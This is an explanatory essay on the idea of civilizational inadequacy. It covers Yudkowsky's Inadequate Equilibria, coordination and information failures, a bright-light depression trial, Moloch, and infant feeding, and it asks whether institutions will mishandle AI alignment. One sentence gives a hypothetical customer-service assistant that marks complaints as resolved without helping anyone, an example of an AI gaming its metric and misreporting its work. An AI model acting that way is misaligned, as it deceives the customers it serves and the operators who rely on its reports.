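# Civilizational inadequacy and the case for pessimism about how humanity will handle AI

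## The claim that institutions fail to use what is known

Civilizational inadequacy is the claim that a society fails to make large, visible improvements even though it has the knowledge and resources to make them. Writers around LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, developed the idea in the 2010s. *Inadequate Equilibria* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a short book from MIRI, gives the fullest statement of it. These writers used the idea to explain failures in medicine, science and monetary policy, and many of them concluded that governments and companies would mishandle AI for the same reasons.

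The pattern turns up in small matters too. Suppose the parents of a school class share news through a messaging app that loses every tenth message. They all know of a better app that is free, but a parent who switches alone will miss the news, because everyone else still posts in the old one. So nobody switches, and the class keeps losing messages for years, although none of the parents is foolish or selfish.

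### Terms

Economists would say that the parents are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by changing their own behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. Suppose each parent gets a benefit of 1 if all use the old app, 3 if all use the new one, and 0 from using either app alone. A parent who moves alone drops from 1 to 0, so everyone stays. Everyone using the new app would also be an equilibrium, since no one would gain by moving back alone, and each parent would be better off by 2. The class is stuck in a coordination failure, an outcome that all the parents would leave if they could move together. Many Nash equilibria involve no failure. For example, when everyone in a country drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left, and people are content with the arrangement.

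Other failures come from asymmetric information, where one party knows something it cannot credibly convey to the party that has to decide. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) repeats an example from Yudkowsky's book about a used car. A sound car is worth $10,000, but the buyer offers only $8,000 because the car might have a hidden fault and the owner would call it sound either way. Some owners of sound cars refuse and leave the market, so bad cars make up a larger share of those on sale and the next buyer offers even less.

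Yudkowsky also distinguishes three properties that people often lump together as "efficiency". A price or estimate is efficient if you cannot predict its average error. Google's share price may well fall tomorrow, but an amateur cannot know that it is too high today. A system is inexploitable if you cannot profit from its errors, even when you can see them. A buyer may be sure that houses in a town are overpriced, but no one can bet against the price of a single house, so the people who see the error cannot push the price down. A field is adequate if people have already made the improvements that would bring at least a given benefit for a given cost. Medicine is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if no one can point to an unused treatment that would save that many people for that price.

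### Three claims that can come apart

The case for pessimism about AI combines three claims: institutions leave known improvements undone, an informed outsider can tell when they have done so, and the people in charge of AI will handle it the same way. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

Some of the evidence that institutions fail to use what is known comes from hospitals. According to figures Alexander quotes from the book, infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins, killed 60,000 patients a year in the United States. Another 200,000 were infected, and their treatment cost an average of $50,000 each. A five-item checklist that included hand-washing cut infections by half or more. If deaths and costs fell in step with infections, hospitals could have saved about 30,000 lives and $5 billion a year, minus the cost of enforcing the checklist. For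 many years, they did not achieve most of those savings.

In his *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2017) praised the book's account of how sensible people together produce terrible results, but doubted that most failures need that explanation. He wrote that in his own struggles with bureaucracies, about two-thirds of the time he could trace the problem to a single person who could have solved it without making anyone worse off and chose not to.

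The claim about outsiders needs a different kind of evidence. Yudkowsky's main example in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of the book, is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money and so costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. This claim was contrarian, meaning that it contradicted the prevailing view of the relevant experts or institutions. A friend asked how he could know, since Japan's ageing population, low employment among women or heavy regulation might also explain the slump. Yudkowsky replied that he had not found the error himself. He had read economists' blogs and believed the economists whose earlier predictions had come true and whose reasoning he could follow.

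His opponents on this point hold some form of epistemic modesty, the view that one's beliefs should mostly follow the balance of opinion among peers and experts. *Inadequacy and Modesty* quotes the software developer Hal Finney, who held an extreme version that counts everyone's opinion. Finney thought people should start with the majority view on any question and leave it only for good and convincing reasons.

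Yudkowsky writes that nobody should be surprised to find the Bank of Japan's economists in error, and then that nobody should be surprised if a decision theorist with little training in economics can pick out the bloggers who have identified the error. The second claim does not follow from the first. If an institution fails because it cannot tell one real warning from a hundred false ones, an amateur who reads the same warnings may do no better. An outsider has an advantage mainly where the facts are available and the insiders lack a reason to act on them. Yudkowsky put the Bank of Japan in that class because its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew. A commenter under the chapter doubted that the case was as clear as Yudkowsky made it, objecting that Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year from 1992 to 2007, not far below the American 2.0%.

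Outsiders can also have good judgement in a world where institutions mostly do well. The book's first chapter retells a joke in which an economist refuses to believe in a $20 bill on the pavement, because someone would have picked it up already. When Yudkowsky asked roughly twenty young people whether they had ever found one, five said they had, one of them twice. Such finds are rare, but a person who sees a bill on a quiet street is still right to try to pick it up.

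The claim about AI mainly concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. If a company trains an assistant to resolve customers' complaints, and the assistant learns to mark them as resolved without helping anyone, alignment has failed in a small way. Pessimists fear the same failure in systems far more capable than people. Whether society prevents it depends on society's strategic competence, meaning its ability to see what matters, choose a sound plan and carry it out. Governments showed some of this competence when they took effective measures against the risk of asteroid impacts. *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (Muehlhauser, 2013) lists this example among the grounds for hope.

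In *Elites and AI* (2013), Muehlhauser, who then directed MIRI, considered separately whether AI would be handled well. He answered "probably not" but said the question needed more investigation. The opinions he collected there give reasons why AI could be handled either better or worse than other problems. Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, observed that nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone, so all parties have a reason to solve the problem, whereas central bank governors had no such incentive to solve theirs. The economist James Miller feared that two rival countries might race to build superhuman AI even if both understood the danger and wished to slow down. Such a race could end badly even if both governments managed hospitals and currencies very well.

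*Inadequate Equilibria* does little to connect its general theory to AI. In *Announcing "Inadequate Equilibria"* (2017), MIRI stated that the book "isn't about AI" and recommended it as an explanation of the background models that the institute used to judge projects and strategies. The opening chapter does discuss AI research. Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015 plenty of effort went into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment. He asks whether he should have inferred from academics' absence that there was no useful work to do on alignment. This question concerns what one research community overlooked, and answering it does not settle how governments or companies will behave once the danger is obvious.

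### How the argument developed

Pessimism about AI was published before the general theory was. In a 2009 comment on LessWrong, Yudkowsky wrote that no competitive or political system would make a world of squabbling AIs safer than an attempt to build a single one correctly. Muehlhauser later cited the comment as a sign of extreme doubt about political elites, but a reader objected that it was about competing AIs, not elites. In his own 2013 posts, Muehlhauser raised the question about elites directly, and his reasons for concern included the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. In 2014 Scott Alexander published *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay that used the name of an ancient god for competitive traps in which everyone gives up something they value and nobody can stop alone. Yudkowsky's book, which set out the vocabulary of adequacy, followed in 2017. By 2022 he was writing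 openly that he expected humanity to fail at alignment without having made a serious attempt. The order of publication is a reason to test the theory on cases that its authors did not choose, though it does not discredit the theory.

### What the loose definition allows

The book defines a field as adequate or inadequate at turning a particular cost into a particular benefit. Doctors could have used every chance to save a life for $10 and still be ignoring a hundred chances to save one for $1,000, so medicine can be judged adequate or inadequate only at a stated price per life.

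Civilizational inadequacy has no such figures. *Inadequacy and Modesty* gives a rough version of the idea and promises to define it later. It supposes that well-regarded economists have published papers on a central bank's mistakes, that accepted theory explains those mistakes, that the elected government has pressed the bank to change course, and that trillions of dollars are at stake. The thesis is that civilization's overall competence is low enough that we should not be surprised to find the bank in the wrong anyway. Readers on LessWrong have complained that the book clearly defines adequacy but not civilizational inadequacy.

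A critic who doesn't state the benefits and drawbacks of an improvement can keep raising the standard. One of those readers remarked that if the standard is an imaginary civilization whose members have 40 more IQ points, every civilization is inadequate, because one can always imagine another 40. The same reader pointed out that every murderer could have saved a life without any sacrifice by not killing. Few people would conclude from a murder that civilization is inadequate, since preventing all murders might take pervasive surveillance and other measures that most people do not want. The missed improvement in the Japanese case has a similar hidden drawback. The Bank could resist the government because the law made it independent, and weakening that independence would sacrifice some of its benefits.

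Yudkowsky's claim about surprise is also weaker than it sounds. He wrote that it would be no surprise if the Bank's governors were competent, and not much of a surprise if they were incompetent. That is compatible with either a 30% or a 70% chance of failure. It is enough to answer someone who insists that the Bank must have had good reasons, but a confident forecast of disaster from AI needs a much higher probability. Going from "failure would not surprise us" to "we should expect failure" requires further evidence.

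Yudkowsky saw part of this danger. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter, he warns that sloppy reasoners will almost always find a way to conclude that a system is inadequate, and he recommends checking each explanation against what else it predicts. For example, if babies were dying of a preventable illness because their parents did not care, we would expect to see few extraordinary efforts to save babies. People do make such efforts, so indifference is probably the wrong explanation.

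The term also doesn't specify how quickly an institution must correct a mistake. Hospitals eventually began to adopt the precautions against central-line infections, and by 2015, according to the passage Alexander quotes, infections had fallen by 43% nationwide. The Bank of Japan changed its policy in 2013 under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and heavy pressure from the prime minister, Shinzo Abe. A pessimist can call these delays inadequacy where an optimist sees the normal pace of reform. With AI, how long a correction takes could matter more than whether it eventually comes. In an essay that Muehlhauser quotes, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, worried that with several new technologies, a society that does the right thing only after trying everything else may by then have lost the chance.

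## How to judge whether a field has missed an easy improvement

It is clear in hindsight that hospitals took too long to adopt the central-line checklist. While an idea is still unused, it is much harder to tell whether the field has overlooked it or whether it would not work. Someone who comes across it can always reason that if it were any good, other people would already be using it.

Sometimes it is sound to reason that if an easy improvement existed, someone would already have made it. In his *Book Review*, Alexander imagines a city full of rich people who love Thai food, with plenty of Thai chefs and cheap ingredients. We can be sure the city has a Thai restaurant, because otherwise somebody could get rich by opening one. But the same reasoning would show that American health care is not overpriced, since otherwise somebody could get rich by opening a cheaper hospital. To find out when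 the inference works, Yudkowsky asks who could have made the improvement and what they would have gained.

### Why share prices are hard to beat

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky explains why he thinks people estimate the short-term relative prices of large companies' shares at least as well as they estimate anything else. Investment firms hire thousands of able people, give them computing clusters and long records of past prices, and pay them by results. These people quickly learn whether they were right. A trader who finds a systematic error of 1% can make a fortune from it, and the trade moves the price towards its correct value. Anyone can correct an error without permission, so one person's failure to notice it does little harm.

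He limits the claim to cases where these conditions hold. Long-term forecasts, for example, get no quick feedback. Employers usually judge share traders against the rest of the stock market rather than against bonds, so he is less sure that shares as a whole are priced correctly relative to bonds.

An efficient price can still change a lot. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of not changing. A rise is more likely than a fall, but the average change is 0.3 × $10 − 0.2 × $15 = $0, so you gain nothing on average by buying. A price can also be efficient for you but not for a company director who has seen unpublished results and may be able to predict the average change.

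Even the stock market cannot be perfectly efficient. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Suppose it costs $1 million a year to study a company. If the share price already reflected everything the research could reveal, an analyst who paid for it would earn nothing from it and would stop. But if every analyst stopped, the price would no longer reflect their findings, and the next person to do the research could profit. The market settles where just enough people do research that their average trading profit covers the cost of the research. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, random changes in the supply of the asset also move the price, so other traders cannot fully infer the analysts' findings from it.

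Yudkowsky accepts a version of this, writing that a liquid market should be just exploitable enough to pay competent professionals what they could earn elsewhere. Outside finance, finding and testing a new treatment also costs money, so even a well-run field will miss some small improvements. A missed improvement counts against a field only if it was clearly worth more than it would have cost to find.

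### Why house prices can stay wrong

A trader who thinks a share is overpriced can short it, which means borrowing some shares, selling them, and buying them back after the price falls. Short selling gives pessimists a way to push a price down, but nobody can short a particular house.

Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale. There are 20,000 buyers who believe that prices can only go up, and 10,000 fund managers who expect the local oil business to collapse and take house prices down with it. All the fund managers can do is refuse to buy. The optimists bid against each other until half of them drop out, and the price ends up at whatever the 10,000 most eager buyers will pay. Many capable people in the town see the error, but they get no reward for correcting it.

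Overpriced houses stay overpriced, but a house that is clearly too cheap sells quickly because any investor can buy it. A buyer who suspects that a house costs too much may therefore be right, but one who thinks they have found a bargain should check for hidden defects.

In the same way, fees can keep an error from being corrected. During the 2016 US presidential election, the betting market PredictIt gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning, while Betfair, a larger market, gave her 80%. Yudkowsky looked into betting on Clinton at PredictIt. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and capped each bet at $850, so he expected to make little more than $30 after taxes. He adds that it would be silly to wish the fees away, because without them other people would already have closed the gap.

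### Why medicine can be competitive and still inadequate

People in medicine may compete fiercely and still save few lives per dollar if they are competing for something else. Medicine also lacks several of the conditions that keep share prices accurate. A researcher who finds a cheap cure does not collect a share of its value to patients, and feedback may take years. A regulator can also block improvements. According to Yudkowsky, the only intravenous feed approved in the United States for certain sick infants killed many of them. Central banking is a clearer case, since only the Bank of Japan's own board could correct the bank's policy.

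Yudkowsky thinks a field that does its official job badly is usually still hard to take over, though newcomers often conclude the opposite. Researchers have already used up their time chasing publications, and funders have already promised their money. A newcomer with a better cure has to compete for the same grants and journal pages as everyone else, and the better cure may not help much in winning them.

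### A model of research with two gatekeepers

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a deliberately simple model of academic research, in which a project happens only if a researcher wants to do it and a funder wants to pay for it. Researchers want citations, and some researcher will take any visible project that yields at least 2 citations per workday. Funders want prestige, which he jokingly measures in microHawkings, each a millionth of the prestige of being associated with Stephen Hawking. Some funder will pay for any project that yields at least 20 microHawkings per dollar, or one Hawking per $50,000.

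Three hypothetical projects each need 100 workdays and $100,000. A project goes ahead only if it would bring at least 200 citations and 2 million microHawkings.

| Project | Citations per workday | MicroHawkings per dollar | Years of healthy life gained | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene study with a famous co-author | 3 | 30 | 10 | Goes ahead |
| Hygiene trial at a famous hospital | 0.5 | 25 | 5,000 | A funder is willing, but no researcher |
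| Trial of an old drug for an obscure disease | 0.5 | 5 | 10,000 | Neither is willing |

Only the gene study goes ahead, although the drug trial would do a thousand times as much good for the same money. Nobody in the model is malicious, and no researcher or funder could get more citations or prestige by switching to the drug trial.

Suppose one researcher decides to care about healthy years instead of citations. She can run the hygiene trial at once, because a funder is already willing to pay for it. Similarly, one altruistic funder could rescue a project that had plenty of citations but too little prestige. The drug trial is harder because it needs both an altruistic researcher and an altruistic funder, and they have to find each other.

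Where only one side is failing, a few altruists can improve a field quickly. If the best neglected project yields 1,000 healthy years per dollar and the next best yields 500, the first altruist takes the best one and the second takes the next. Each time, the best project left undone yields less per dollar, so the field meets a higher standard.

Yudkowsky admits that the model has gaps, since academia matches researchers with funders much less smoothly than a stock exchange matches buyers with sellers. A project that would satisfy both might never happen because they never meet. The model also leaves out salaries. A rich funder could pay a researcher enough to make up for the lost citations, and then one altruist would be sufficient after all. Yudkowsky partly allows for this when he writes that individuals who are not billionaires usually can't fix grossly inadequate systems.

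The model does help with his question about AI alignment, which academics mostly ignored before 2015. If alignment papers would have earned few citations and little prestige, academics would have stayed away even if there was useful work to do. Their absence would then be weak evidence that the problem was hopeless or unimportant. It would also be weak evidence that the available work was any good, because worthless projects earn few citations and little prestige too.

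### Light bulbs for winter depression

Yudkowsky applied this kind of reasoning to his wife's severe seasonal affective disorder, a form of depression that returns each winter. The standard treatment is to sit for about half an hour each morning in front of a light box, a lamp that delivers 10,000 lux (a measure of the light reaching a surface) at close range. By 2014 she had tried a light box for an hour a day without success, but winter sunshine in Chile had worked. So he hung 65 LED bulbs in the living room and another 65 in her bedroom, for about $600. He reports that her symptoms mostly went away in the winter of 2015 and partly in the winter of 2016, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

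Before buying the bulbs, he had looked online for anyone who had tried this and found nothing. He gives the sceptic's argument that this should have stopped him. About 7% of the population has severe winter depression, and about half of the cases tested respond to light boxes. Extra bulbs might therefore help some 3% of Americans, or 9 million people, at about $1,000 each. If the idea worked, a company could have sold them the equipment, so proposing it amounts to claiming that companies have overlooked a $9 billion market.

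The sceptic's figure for severe cases is probably too high. *Phototherapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder* (White, 2025) puts the share of Americans with the disorder at 0.5% to 2.4%. If half of them do not respond to a light box, the market shrinks to between 750,000 and 3.6 million people. That is still a lot of customers, but a company that paid for the trials would have had trouble keeping them, because anyone who read the results could buy ordinary bulbs from a shop. The company could therefore have earned very little even if the treatment was worth billions to patients.

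Yudkowsky's own answer was that researchers had too little to gain from trying odd ideas. He found it plausible that nobody had formally tested the first idea he thought of.

### What researchers had already tried

In fact, researchers had tried something close to it. *Patients' Experience of Winter Depression and Light Room Treatment* (Rastad, Wetterberg and Martin, 2017) describes Swedish light rooms, where small groups of patients sit among white walls and white-covered furniture for two hours a day at about 1,500 lux. Wetterberg and his colleagues designed the first one in the 1970s for hormone research, and Swedish researchers used light rooms in treatment studies in the 1980s and 1990s. According to *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder* (2008), light rooms were the most common way to give light therapy in Sweden. In the trial it reports, 13 of 24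 people improved by at least half after light-room treatment, compared with none of 24 on a waiting list.

Yudkowsky estimated the light in his apartment at about 2,000 lux, not much brighter than a Swedish light room. The new part of his idea was to keep the lights on all day at home. He checked further than most people would, ordering a $6 second-hand collection of papers on seasonal affective disorder, and found no experiment like his in it either. He said he would not bet at odds far from even on whether anyone had tested more light.

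That caution was right, because a failed search is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a relevant study exists, and a 40% chance that your search would find it if it does. After you find nothing, the chance that a study exists is still 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or about 38%. An amateur who does not know the term "light room" may have much less than a 40% chance of finding it. Some knowledge never appears in journals. Norman Rosenthal, the psychiatrist who published the first clinical report on light therapy for the disorder in 1984, says in *Light Therapy* (2026) that he sometimes puts patients with severe winter depression in front of several light boxes, though he does not say when he began doing so.

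Nobody had tested all-day light at home, also for some good reasons. Very bright lighting used to be expensive, and cheap LEDs were fairly new, so earlier researchers had not missed an easy improvement. Some researchers also had grounds to doubt that more light would help. In *Low-intensity blue-enriched white light (750 lux) and standard bright light*, Meesters, Dekker and colleagues (2011) suspected that the brightness of standard treatment might already saturate the relevant cells in the eye. They found that 750 lux of bluish light worked as well as the standard 10,000. Philips Lighting was one of the institutions behind the study, so at least one company with lamps to sell was looking for better treatments, although it was testing dimmer light.

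But the light rooms only partly vindicate the field. Light rooms and light boxes had both been in use for decades, yet nobody had directly compared them until Yudkowsky's book prompted a trial.

### The trial

Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*. They randomly assigned 62 patients to four weeks of treatment, either in a very bright room at home for at least six hours a day or in front of a standard light box for half an hour a day. Each bright room used 40 to 70 LED bulbs and cost around €350.

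Both groups improved by similar amounts. In the preprint, Sandkühler and colleagues (2021) report that scores on a symptom questionnaire fell by an average of 11.6 points in the bright rooms and 13.2 points with the light box, from starting points of 26.3 and 27.9. The trial was too small to show which treatment is better. Based on the spread of the scores, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points in favour of the light box to 3 points in favour of the bright room. The trial had no placebo group, so some of the improvement in both groups may have had other causes.

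The trial's bulbs gave off far more light than a light box but hung much further away, so the light reaching patients' eyes was not very bright, averaging about 1,400 to 1,800 lux. Because patients sat in it for nearly seven hours a day, their total exposure was still almost twice that of the light-box group. Patients whose rooms were brighter than the median improved by 16.7 points, compared with 8.9 for the others. This fits the idea that more light works better, but the researchers did not assign patients to brighter or dimmer rooms, and people who had smaller rooms or hung the bulbs more carefully may have differed in other ways.

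A light box had already failed to help Yudkowsky's wife, but the trial did not select patients like her. According to the preprint, it enrolled patients diagnosed with winter depression who spent enough time at home, and excluded anyone who had used light therapy in the previous four months. The preprint mentions no requirement that a light box had failed. The light-box group also improved about as much as patients in earlier studies, which suggests that these were not people for whom light boxes don't work.

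The trial suggests that a bright room may be a reasonable alternative to a light box for ordinary patients, who can move about during treatment instead of sitting 20 centimetres from a lamp. It does not show whether a bright room helps people when a light box has failed. To test that, researchers would have to recruit patients who had used a light box properly without success and randomly assign them to a bright room or a dimmer one. Yudkowsky's prediction was about these patients, so the existing trial did not test it. He wrote that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably, but he expected it to work often enough to be worth trying for people with severe, resistant winter depression.

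The trial's origins fit the two-gatekeeper model quite well. Sandkühler and her co-author Jan Brauner wrote in their LessWrong announcement, *Preprint is out*, that the book had inspired the study and that Yudkowsky had helped them find funding. The money came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit, and one private donor. Both the researchers and the funders came to the project through a community that cared about the question for unusual reasons. But the Swedish trial of 2008 took place long before the book, so the ordinary system was able to support research on bright rooms.

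### Remembered successes

Yudkowsky calls his wife's recovery a cherry-picked example. A reader who wants to know how often this way of thinking works would also need to hear about the times it failed. He mentions one failure, his endorsement of the writer Gary Taubes's theories about the causes of the obesity epidemic, which he came to regard as a bad mistake. Alexander compares the problem to an investing book that recommends buying shares because Warren Buffett became rich that way, but leaves out the people who bought shares and lost their savings.

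Reports of home remedies are subject to the same kind of selection. *MORE LUX*, a post on the site Meaningness, reports that a home-built 90,000-lumen set-up worked better for its builder than commercial lamps. People who hang up dozens of bulbs and feel no better have less reason to write about it. People can also recover without an effective treatment. *BioClock*, the protocol for a newer trial, cites an experiment with 96 patients in which 61% of those given bright light recovered after three weeks, as did 32% of those given only dim light. If a hundred people tried useless bulbs and recovered at about the dim-light rate, about thirty could sincerely report success.

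His wife's case is somewhat better evidence than a typical anecdote, because she had been ill for years, a light box had already failed, and she did less well during the winter she spent mostly under fewer lights. But she is still only one patient, and she and her husband both knew which treatment she was getting.

Buying the bulbs was still reasonable. They cost $600, and the alternative was her spending several months of every year in another hemisphere. If a cure was worth $10,000 to the couple, a 6% chance of success was enough to justify buying them. He would have been right to try the bulbs even if he thought that they would probably fail and that psychiatrists had overlooked nothing. Claiming that psychiatry has missed a treatment for millions of people requires much stronger evidence than deciding to try the bulbs.

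## Why institutions leave known problems unsolved

Neither Yudkowsky nor his wife's doctors could be sure that more light would help her. In other cases, people in a field know of a problem and a likely remedy but don't apply the remedy for years. *Inadequate Equilibria* groups the reasons into three types: the people who decide gain nothing from deciding well, the people who know the answer cannot convince those who decide, or everyone is stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium that they could leave only by moving together.

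### When the people who decide do not benefit

Suppose a hospital manager could spend $100,000 a year enforcing hand-washing rules and prevent twenty infections that cost $50,000 each to treat. Society would be $900,000 better off. But if insurers pay for the treatment, the hospital pays for enforcement and saves nothing. It may even lose income, since it can no longer bill for the extra care. The manager may sincerely want fewer infections, but preventing them would strain her budget, and patients rarely see the infection rates that might lead them to choose another hospital.

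Yudkowsky describes the same problem in research. A scientist who first suggests an effect can become famous, while one who confirms it with a large study gets little credit, because the most prestigious journals seldom publish replications. Scientists therefore run many small, suggestive studies and too few large ones that could settle whether an effect is real.

Known problems can get solved when the people who decide do bear the consequences, as happened with anaesthesia. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes, the legal scholars David Hyman and Charles Silver report that by the 1950s between 1 and 10 patients died per 10,000 uses of anaesthesia, and the rate then barely moved for more than two decades. In the mid-1980s American anaesthetists adopted common safety standards, and deaths eventually fell to less than a hundredth of the earlier rate. Patients often sued when something went wrong, and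 an anaesthetist who had ignored the standards was much more likely to lose the case.

But patients could also sue before the 1980s. Hyman and Silver suspect that anaesthetists had got used to a death rate that was excellent compared with the rest of medicine, and saw each death as unavoidable bad luck. This habit of mind does not fit easily into any of Yudkowsky's three groups.

### When the people who know cannot prove it

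The used-car example comes from the economist George Akerlof, who explained in 1970 how hidden knowledge can ruin a market. Suppose that 60 of every 100 used cars are sound and worth $10,000, while 40 have hidden faults and are worth $5,000. The average value is 0.6 × $10,000 + 0.4 × $5,000 = $8,000, so a buyer who can't tell them apart might offer only $8,000 for any car. If half the owners of sound cars refuse that price, 30 sound cars and 40 faulty ones remain, and the average value drops to about $7,140. More owners of sound cars then leave, and the price can fall until only faulty cars are on sale at $5,000. An owner who would have sold a sound car for $9,000 and a buyer who would have paid that for it never make a deal.

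Sellers can sometimes fix this kind of market. For example, if a car's owner promises to pay for any repairs in the first year, the buyer has a reason to believe the car is sound, because the promise would be expensive to keep if it were not. Simply saying the car is sound is weaker evidence, since the owner of a bad car can say so just as easily.

Yudkowsky thinks public attention works like a used-car market without warranties. Thousands of campaigners claim their cause is urgent, and listeners cannot check most of the claims, so they discount them all. Someone who has discovered that a treatment is killing patients therefore sounds much like a crank. That person will have even more trouble being heard if the problem has no obvious villain and takes some biochemistry to understand.

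He also puts cognitive biases in this group, by what he calls a "sleight-of-hand". He reasons that if you can see that an official is biased but can't convince the official, you have information that you can't convey. This makes the scheme tidier but less useful. A public record of each adviser's past forecasts might help an official who can't tell good advice from bad, but an official who refuses to listen would ignore it.

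### When everyone would have to move together

Craigslist is an American classified ads site where, as Yudkowsky describes it, buyers and sellers cannot rate each other. Imagine a rival site that has ratings and would be better for everyone. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the buyer's benefit and the second is the seller's.

| | Seller uses Craigslist | Seller uses the new site |
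|---|---|---|
| **Buyer uses Craigslist** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Buyer uses the new site** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

As with the parents' messaging apps, both arrangements are Nash equilibria because anyone who moves alone drops to 0, so people can stay in the worse one indefinitely. If *p* is the chance that the buyers have moved, a seller gains by moving only if 3*p* > 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 40%. When the new site opens, nobody has reason to believe the chance is that high.

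In practice the trap is easier to escape than this suggests, because a seller can post the same ad on both sites in a few minutes. A company can also launch a new site to users it already has. Craigslist began by gathering buyers and sellers in San Francisco, but when Facebook opened its marketplace in 2016, the buyers and sellers already had Facebook accounts.

Prestigious journals are harder to leave because employers also use their names to judge researchers. A hiring committee cannot read everything that 200 applicants have written, so it looks at where they published. Able researchers therefore send their best work to these journals, which makes the names a fair guide to ability and gives committees a reason to keep using them. Economists call this a signalling equilibrium. A committee that ignored the names would probably hire weaker people, and a young researcher who avoided the famous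 journals would get fewer job offers. This lets publishers charge high prices for journals that academics write and review without pay. A few entire editorial boards have resigned and started new journals, but most prestigious journals have kept their position.

Beliefs about other people's beliefs can make a bad equilibrium harder to leave. In *Moloch’s Toolbox (2/2)*, another chapter of the book, Yudkowsky imagines investors who think other investors prefer entrepreneurs with red hair. A young company has to raise money several times, and it closes if it fails to do so even once. An early investor would lose money on a blond founder with a good business, because later investors would not invest. The pattern can persist even if no investor thinks hair colour matters. Yudkowsky saw something similar among AI researchers, who in 2017 often told him they worried about the safety of very capable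 AI but did not dare say so openly.

Such a silence can end abruptly. Yudkowsky's example is gay marriage in the United States. He thinks public opinion shifted slowly while journalists kept treating support for it as a political blunder, until some politicians supported it without suffering for it and others quickly followed. A sceptical character in the same chapter offers a simpler explanation, that opinion shifted until the opponents could no longer win. Both explanations involve a slow change followed by a sudden one. To tell them apart, you would have to find out whether politicians had been underestimating their voters' support in the years before.

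One remedy is an assurance contract, a pledge that takes effect only if enough other people make it. A thousand researchers could each promise to leave a journal once 999 others had promised the same, so no one would run the risk of leaving alone. A reader of the chapter proposed an app for such pledges but noted that it would suit only causes people can safely support in public. It therefore wouldn't help the worried AI researchers unless they could sign anonymously until enough others had signed.

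### What "Meditations on Moloch" adds

Yudkowsky named these chapters after Scott Alexander's essay, which took the figure of Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander uses Moloch as a metaphor because he thinks picturing a demon in charge of the world makes it easier to notice that nobody is.

In several of Alexander's traps, unlike the Craigslist case, the better outcome would not last even if people reached it. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, retells his story of a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, they earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone installs one, everyone earns $700. But a farmer who then switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste. He earns $999 while the others drop to $699.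 He gains the same $299 however many others use filters, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pollute.

The difference affects the remedy. If buyers and sellers all moved to a better site, they would stay there voluntarily, but the fish farmers would need inspections and fines for as long as they shared the lake. Yudkowsky writes in his book that it is no surprise people struggle to sustain such cooperation without enforcement. His frustration is with cases where people fail to reach a better arrangement even though it would be stable.

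Alexander also argues that competition can make things steadily worse, whereas the Craigslist trap only keeps them as they are. If one company cuts costs by treating its workers badly, its rivals may have to copy it or close, and over time companies drop whatever doesn't help them compete. He applies the same reasoning to arms races, and pessimists later applied it to AI companies.

Nintil replies that people are not wholly selfish and usually have to deal with each other again. Repeated dealings do change the fish farmers' incentives. Suppose they agree that if anyone cheats, they will all switch off their filters for good. A cheater gains $299 in the first month and loses $700 every month after. Cheating would pay only for a farmer who valued a dollar next month at less than about 30 cents today. But 999 farmers would have to ruin themselves to punish one man, and he might not believe they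 would. A fine of $300 a month would be enough to deter him, provided somebody checked the filters.

The agreement doesn't have to include everyone, either. If 400 farmers install filters and the other 600 keep polluting, each of the 400 earns $100 a month instead of nothing. Each of the 600 earns $400, which will tempt members to leave, but the pact is still worth having if its members can hold each other to it.

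Nintil adds that some of Alexander's examples may not be coordination failures. If a factory owner keeps his workers in a dangerous building because he does not care about them, he is getting the outcome he prefers. An agreement with other factory owners would help only if he wanted the building to be safer.

### Infants fed on soybean oil

Yudkowsky's most detailed case concerns babies who need intravenous feeding, often because too little of their bowel works for them to live on ordinary food (short bowel syndrome). In the United States, the fat in their feed came from soybean oil for decades. Many of these babies develop liver disease, which usually appears first as cholestasis, a build-up of bile in the liver. Omegaven, made by Fresenius Kabi, supplies fat from fish oil instead. Yudkowsky wrote that American babies were dying because the law kept hospitals from using Omegaven freely.

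He traced this to all three causes:

- **Decision-makers who do not benefit.** No researcher would gain much from running a large, decisive trial, and a doctor who gave a baby an unapproved product could lose their job.
- **Asymmetric information.** Few people know how the body processes these fats, and those who do know could not get the public to listen.
- **Bad equilibria.** Journals reward discoveries because universities do, hospitals fear lawsuits if they depart from the rules, and politicians avoid subjects that journalists do not take seriously. None of them would gain by changing alone.

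His figures came from a popular diet book, which took them from *Parenteral fish oil improves outcomes in patients with parenteral nutrition-associated liver injury* (2009). The researchers gave fish oil to 42 infants with short bowel syndrome who had developed cholestasis on soybean oil. Three of them died and one had a liver transplant. Of 49 similar infants who received only soybean oil, 12 died and 6 had transplants. The diet book's rates, 9% with fish oil and 37% with soybean oil, combine deaths and transplants.

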